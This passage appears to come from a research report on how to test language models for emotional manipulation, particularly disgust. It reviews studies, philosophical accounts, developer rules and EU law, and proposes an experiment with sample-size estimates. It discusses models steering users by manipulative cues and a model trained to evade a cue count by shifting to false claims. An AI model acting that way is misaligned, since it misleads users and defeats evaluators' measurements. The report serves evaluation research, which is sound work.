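An emotional message from a model can also cause unintended disgust. *The AI-Authorship Effect* reports seven preregistered experiments on marketing. When people believed that an AI had written a company's emotional message, they were less loyal to the company and less willing to recommend it than when they believed a human had written the same kind of message. They also found the message less authentic and felt more "moral disgust", and these two reactions statistically accounted for the loss of goodwill.

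The effect was weaker when the message was factual, when the AI had only edited it, when the AI signed it, and when people thought that companies wrote most of their marketing with AI. The effect reversed when people believed the sender was reusing a message that somebody else had written. People therefore seem to object less to emotion from a machine than to a sender who claims a feeling but has somebody or something else express it.

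This disgust is directed at the sender, not the subject of the message. If advocates of a ban on cultured meat published a moving letter from a rancher and then had to admit that a model wrote it, readers might think worse of the advocates without changing their view of the meat. The word "disgust" is also ambiguous here, since the participants may only have meant that they thought the company was dishonest.

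Users normally know when they are talking to a chatbot, so ordinary conversations resemble the condition in which the AI signed its own message. The penalty should therefore be smaller in conversations than for posts, letters and advertisements that a person passes off as their own. It may also shrink as people start to assume that most such text is machine-written.

Political arguments might be affected in a similar way. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive. The marketing experiments suggest that the label would weaken an emotional argument more than a factual one. But those experiments measured loyalty to a company rather than agreement with a policy, so the effect still needs to be tested on political arguments.

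### The missing experiment on disgust

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied disgust in text written by a language model and then measured readers' opinions. The political studies in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* examine other questions, such as whether a model's messages match those of professional consultants and whether tailoring them to the reader helps. An experiment on disgust may exist in a field that such surveys do not cover, perhaps marketing or food research, but the literature on AI persuasion offers only indirect evidence.

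Of DeepMind's eight cues, vilification is the closest to disgust. Comparing immigrants to vermin, for example, both maligns them and invites disgust. But a model can also malign a group without evoking disgust. If it accuses bankers of greed, readers are more likely to feel angry. Vilification also tells readers who is to blame, which could change their minds by itself. The positive association between vilification and belief change is therefore poor evidence that disgust persuades, even if vilification does cause the change.

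The eight cues would also be awkward to apply to a disgusting text. A model that called the makers of cultured meat filthy would be maligning a group. If it described the meat as grey flesh rotting in a contaminated vat, a coder might count an appeal to fear, because the description exaggerates a danger, or might count nothing, because meat is not a group of people and no other cue fits. Vilification was associated with more belief change and fear with less, so the DeepMind results do not show whether the repulsive description would help or hurt the case for a ban.

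## How to evaluate a model for manipulation through emotion

Evaluators need a definition of manipulation before they can test for it. A list of cues is not enough, because similar language can be fair in one text and unfair in another. Suppose a model writes a true account of a factory farm where hens stand among rotting carcasses and breathe ammonia from their own droppings. It also writes a post describing an ethnic minority as lice infesting a city. Both texts would disgust many readers, but most people would call only the second manipulative, and philosophers and legal scholars disagree about why.

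### Three accounts of manipulation

Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulating someone means trying to put them in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. On this account, evoking emotion is not wrong in itself. If a man really is dangerous, making a friend afraid of him is not manipulation. The factory-farm text is acceptable if disgust fits the conditions it describes and those conditions matter to the reader's choice. The post is manipulative because it likens people to lice, evoking a disgust that doesn't fit them.

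It is unclear whose standards determine which emotions fit a situation. Noggle originally answered that the manipulator's own standards do, so a racist who sincerely finds a minority disgusting would not be manipulating anyone by spreading that disgust. This answer is even less useful for a language model, since nobody knows whether a model has standards of its own. Evaluators would have to choose a standard themselves and defend it.

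Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. This definition fits covert chatbots well. The one that Velez and colleagues built, which slipped political arguments into everyday tasks, would be suspect even if every argument was fair and unemotional. But the definition is harder to apply to the post about lice, because its purpose is obvious. A reader who sees exactly what the writer is doing has read hateful propaganda but perhaps hasn't been manipulated. Guilt trips raise the same problem, because people often recognize them and still give in.

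Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The post gives readers nothing to deliberate about, while the factory-farm text gives them facts. But the farm text might also be manipulative if it were so revolting that readers couldn't think about anything else, such as the price of food. Evaluators could partly test for this by giving readers a strong counterargument afterwards. If the counterargument changes fewer minds among people who read the revolting version than among people who read a plain one, the disgust has probably interfered with their thinking.

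The most practical test combines these accounts. An emotional passage counts as manipulative if the feeling does not fit the facts, if the feeling is irrelevant to the decision, or if the writer hides the attempt to influence. The description of cultured meat as grey flesh rotting in a contaminated vat is manipulative on the first ground, because it is false.

### Can disgust be a good guide?

Whether disgust can ever fit a moral question is disputed. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended it in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but held that in crucial cases it expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included incest between father and daughter, sex with animals, and eating human flesh. He wrote that nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of these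 acts, and that this failure doesn't make the horror suspect. Haidt also found that people couldn't give reasons when he asked them about the brother and sister who sleep together, but he was describing how people judge, whereas Kass was recommending that they judge this way.

If Kass is right, people who recoil from cultured meat may have noticed something wrong that they can't put into words, and a revolting text might help others notice it. But Kass conceded that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, and he gave no reliable way to tell wise disgust from prejudice, such as the disgust many white Americans once felt at interracial marriage.

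The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied to this kind of argument in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust rests on ideas of contamination and on a wish to escape our own animal bodies, with their fluids and decay. People project those qualities onto groups they want to keep down, and have done so to Jews, women and gay men. Indignation, by contrast, includes a claim that somebody has done harm, which other people can check. Nussbaum therefore rejected disgust as a reason to make an act illegal. On her view, the post about lice is a typical use of disgust in politics.

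Nussbaum's argument also counts against the factory-farm text. Filth is a poor measure of suffering, since a spotless cage can be as cruel as a dirty one. A campaigner could answer that disgust only gets the reader's attention, and that the cruelty is the reason to object. The legal scholar Dan Kahan goes further and defends disgust as a way of recognizing and condemning cruelty. Indignation, too, has led people to persecute minorities over crimes that never happened. Nussbaum can reply that evidence may refute an accusation of crime but not a feeling of contamination.

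Evaluators can avoid settling this dispute by rewriting the text in plain words, removing anything false, and checking whether what remains is a reason for the same conclusion. After these steps, the factory-farm text still describes sick birds and bad air, but nothing remains of the post about lice. The procedure would be unfair to Kass, who thinks some good reasons are hard to put in plain words. But an evaluator who accepted his view would have no way to mark down any appeal to disgust.

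### What the developers' rules say

Under the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, Claude may appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but must never use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported the constitution's publication in January. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. The wording about accuracy and relevance is close to Noggle's account, and the definition is close to Sunstein's. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society more than any individual could.

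These rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request does not break them, even if the essay says things Claude would not say for itself. Whether Claude should help someone manipulate other people depends instead on Anthropic's rules about avoiding harm, which generally set a higher standard for what Claude does unprompted than for what a user asks it to do.

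OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A model must never try to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and the examples of steering include psychological manipulation and selective emphasis. But most persuasion is allowed on request, so a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get arguments for taxes. Developers can also instruct the model to argue for one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that users might not know about the instruction. On the hidden-influence account, this could be manipulative even if the arguments are calm. Under a separate rule, OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

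OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which has five core values. One is to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar overall to the previous version, with the rule on large-scale manipulation unchanged. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

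Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Evaluators can use the documents mainly as a standard to test against. Both companies distinguish unprompted persuasion from persuasion on request, so evaluators should score the two separately.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond company policy and bans some manipulation outright. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Inhumain's *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, lists four conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

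1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, concerns "appreciably impairing" people's "ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. This condition covers effects as well as aims, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in the second condition.

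The harm condition excludes many cases. If a model used disgust to get someone to sign a petition against cultured meat, it would be hard to call the signature a significant harm, because signing a petition is an ordinary political choice. The post about lice is more likely to meet the condition, since harm to another group of people also counts, but a regulator would still need evidence that the post distorted people's decisions. A model can therefore break its developer's rules on manipulation without breaking this law.

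### Process harm and outcome harm

The company rules and the law differ in the kind of harm they address. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Persuasion causes process harm when it undermines someone's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is what follows from the decision, such as lost money, a refused vaccine or an attack on a minority.

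Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. A model that uses an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting has done process harm, even though the outcome is good. Conversely, an investor might lose everything after a model gives an accurate, balanced account of a risky investment, and the model may have done nothing wrong.

DeepMind measured propensity and efficacy, which correspond only roughly to process harm and outcome harm. A high propensity to use manipulative cues is evidence of process harm if the cues bypass reasoning. Efficacy, or how much people's beliefs and actions change, is not by itself evidence of outcome harm, because the change may do them good. An evaluator also has to judge whether the change left them worse off, which is what people disagree about on most political questions. It is easier to test whether the emotion changed anyone's mind.

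### An experiment with six kinds of text

An experiment on disgust in model-written text could cross three kinds of wording (neutral, disgusting and frightening) with two amounts of factual content (two claims and twelve). Each participant would read one text in favour of a ban on cultured meat. The texts with two claims would include harmless background material to make them as long as the others.

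The three wordings must make identical claims. The table shows how this might work for a single claim.

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | No study has followed people who eat cultured meat for twenty years. |
| Disgust | No study has followed people who swallow this damp, tank-grown flesh for twenty years. |
| Fear | Eat cultured meat for twenty years and you are the experiment, because no study has followed anyone that long. |

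Even these sentences aren't perfectly matched. "Damp" is a small factual claim, and the frightening version hints at a danger that the neutral one neither suggests nor rules out. Fear is particularly hard to add without adding information, because it is always fear of something. Before the main experiment, independent readers who don't know which version they have should list every claim that each text states or implies. Researchers should then remove any claim that appears in only one version, or add it to the other two.

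Some facts are disgusting even in plain language. For example, producers have sometimes grown cells in serum from the blood of unborn calves. If the neutral version included this fact, it might disgust readers too, which would shrink the difference between the two versions. It is better to leave such facts out of the main experiment and test them separately, for example with the factory-farm text.

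The model under evaluation should write perhaps thirty texts for each of the six combinations, and each participant should read one at random. With only one text per combination, a single clumsy phrase could decide the result. Two more groups would make the experiment more informative. One would read about an unrelated subject, to show how much the texts persuade overall. The other would read what the model writes when a user asks it only to be persuasive. If that text is emotional, the results from the six main groups show whether the emotion helps to persuade.

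This design tests fixed texts because a model in conversation would adapt its claims to each reply, so the versions would no longer match. As a result, the experiment can't detect pressure that builds up over a long exchange.

### Checking the emotion and the effect

Participants should report their feelings using several terms, including "grossed out", "queasy", "afraid", "angry" and "creeped out", because "disgusted" alone is too ambiguous. Evaluators should also ask what or whom the feeling was about, since readers may be angry with the writer. The disgusting texts pass the manipulation check only if they clearly increase nausea and revulsion, and increase them more than anger.

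Participants who report their feelings before their opinions may realize that the text has influenced them and correct for it. If they report their feelings much later, the feelings may have passed. A reasonable compromise is to test beforehand what the texts make a separate group of readers feel, then ask a random half of the main sample about their feelings before their opinions and the rest afterward.

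The main outcome is support for a ban on a scale from 0 to 100. As a measure of action, participants could sign one of two real petitions, one on each side, or neither. They could also divide a small bonus between themselves and real organizations on either side.

Four weeks later, the evaluators would ask about the ban again without showing the text. A difference that has disappeared by then may still matter if the text reached people just before a vote, but a lasting effect is usually more worrying.

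### How many people the test needs

Under the sample-size rule from earlier, n = 15.7 / d² people per group, smaller effects need much larger samples. The points in the table are based on a standard deviation of 25 for people's answers. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% interval if the experiment found a difference of exactly zero.

| True effect (d) | Points out of 100 | People per group | Six groups | Effect that a null result could still hide |
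|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 98 | about 590 | 0.28 |
| 0.11 | 2.75 | 1,300 | 7,800 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,300 | 37,800 | 0.03 |

The sample size in the first row is large enough to detect an effect about as large as that of a whole persuasive conversation. The one in the second row would detect the average effect that Landy and Goodwin found for incidental disgust. Nobody has a good estimate of the effect of disgusting wording when the facts are held constant, so it is prudent to plan for an effect of 0.11 or less. Finding no effect with 98 people per group doesn't show that a model is harmless, because a test of that size rules out only effects above 7 points.

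The rule gives the number of people needed in each group when comparing two groups. If disgust works equally well with few claims and with many, evaluators can pool the results from both versions, and each group needs only half as many people.

The interaction is harder to measure. It shows whether disgust makes more difference when a text has few facts than when it has many:

interaction = (disgust − neutral, few claims) − (disgust − neutral, many claims)

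This calculation uses four averages instead of two, and each adds its own random error. The variance doubles, so the number of people needed in each of the four groups doubles too, to 31.4 / d², where d is now the size of the interaction. An interaction is also usually smaller than the effects it compares. Suppose disgust adds 0.11 when there are few claims and 0.055 when there are many. Detecting the interaction, 0.055, then requires about 10,400 people in each group, or more than 41,000 in total. Detecting the average effect of disgust across the same four groups requires about 1,150 in each, one-ninth as many.

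Asking for people's opinions before they read the text makes the experiment more precise. If the answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance in the second, so the experiment needs about 470 people per group instead of 1,300. But people asked beforehand may guess the purpose of the experiment or stick to their first answer to be consistent.

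Measuring whether the effect lasts requires even more people. If 40% of an effect of 0.40 remains after four weeks, as in the longer-lasting results from the *Science* study, evaluators need about 610 people per group to detect the remaining d of 0.16. If 30% of participants don't come back, they have to start with nearly 880 per group. For an initial effect of 0.11, they would need to start with more than 11,000 per group under the same assumptions. A realistic programme would therefore run the six-way comparison once with a large sample and retest only the most effective wording after a month.

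### How such a test could mislead

Simulated readers would make these samples cheap. An evaluator could have one language model write the texts and another answer as 40,000 different voters. But the second model has no body, so it can't feel nausea and can only predict what a disgusted person would say. James Bisbee and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that ChatGPT's answers varied less than those of real respondents. This alone can inflate an effect size, because halving the standard deviation doubles d for the same shift in points. Simulated readers are still useful for finding confusing sentences or unmatched claims before real people take part.

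Having a model count manipulative cues is a convenient way to measure propensity, but it doesn't measure the effect on readers. In DeepMind's policy studies, models instructed to manipulate used more than three times as many cues, with no detectable change in beliefs. A count can also penalize an accurate text and miss a manipulative one. A true description of a factory farm can be full of revolting detail, while a passing mention of "vat-grown flesh" in an answer about dinner contains almost none. The judge model should therefore assess whether the emotion fits the facts, and evaluators should compare its verdicts with those of people who disagree politically about the issue.

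Asking readers how persuasive a text was is also an unreliable way to measure persuasion. Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies in 2018 that had both such ratings and a measure of actual persuasion, and found that the ratings identified the more persuasive message only slightly more often than chance. People may rate a revolting text as powerful because it was memorable, or as weak because they disliked it, whether or not it changed their opinion.

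A small average effect can hide a large effect on a vulnerable minority. Suppose a revolting text moves the most easily disgusted tenth of readers by 0.5 standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.05, and an evaluator would need 6,300 people per group to detect it. If a questionnaire could identify the sensitive tenth in advance, 63 of them per group would be enough. Participants should answer it at least a week earlier, so that questions about vomit and maggots don't affect their mood during the experiment. Evaluators should also name this subgroup in their preregistered plan, because earlier claims about people who are especially susceptible to disgust have replicated poorly.

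Opposite reactions can cancel out. If a text moves half its readers 0.3 standard deviations towards a ban and the other half 0.3 away from it, the average effect is zero even though the text moved every reader. The standard deviation of the answers rises by only about 4%, which takes roughly 4,200 people per group to detect. It is more efficient to predict who will react against the text, such as people who already support cultured meat, and test them separately.

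Ethical constraints also limit what researchers can conclude. No ethics committee should let them show thousands of people the strongest propaganda a model can write about a real minority. Researchers can use milder texts or invented groups, but if those don't persuade anyone, stronger texts about real people still might. Researchers must also warn participants beforehand that they may read something revolting. The most squeamish will tend to drop out then, and they may be the people such texts affect most.

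Researchers normally explain a deception as soon as the session ends, but doing so may undo the effect they want to measure at the follow-up a month later. Leaving people with false beliefs about their food for four weeks would be hard to justify. Postponing the full explanation until after the follow-up is much less risky if every claim in the texts is true, which is another reason to vary the wording and keep invented facts out of the experiment.

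### Should a model lose marks for tactics that fail?

There is a good case for marking a model down if it uses disgusting wording whenever a user asks about cultured meat, even if the experiment finds that the wording changes nobody's opinion. Process harm does not depend on success, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. The developers' own rules also concern what a model tries to do. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude never "tries to convince people" by exploiting their weaknesses, and the 2025 Model Spec forbade any attempt to steer users for the model's own ends.

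A null result is also less reassuring when a model has many users. If a tactic changed the mind of one reader in a thousand, it would change 100,000 minds among 100 million users. An experiment would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect that difference on a question where opinion is evenly divided. A later model might also use the same tactic more skilfully, and an early record of the tendency would then be useful to evaluators.

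The main argument against marking models down for emotional cues is that it could change the models for the worse. Developers train models to score well, and the easiest way to lower a count of emotional cues is to remove emotional words. A model trained this way might describe a famine in flat, bureaucratic language, or refuse to write a charity appeal. It might also become more persuasive if appeals to guilt put people off, as DeepMind's correlations might suggest. The model could use factual claims instead, including false ones, and the experiments so far give more reason to worry about those than about emotional appeals.

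The objection is a strong one against counting every emotional word, but much weaker against penalizing emotion that is false, irrelevant or concealed. A model should lose marks for using such emotion unprompted, even if it has no measurable effect, because no user has asked for it and nothing is lost by leaving it out. If a user has requested a partisan text, the evaluator should give more weight to the harm the text is likely to do to other people. Propensity and efficacy should remain separate scores. If they are combined, a model that manipulates constantly but ineffectively could get the same mark as one that manipulates rarely but effectively, although the first needs different training and the second may already have changed people's minds.
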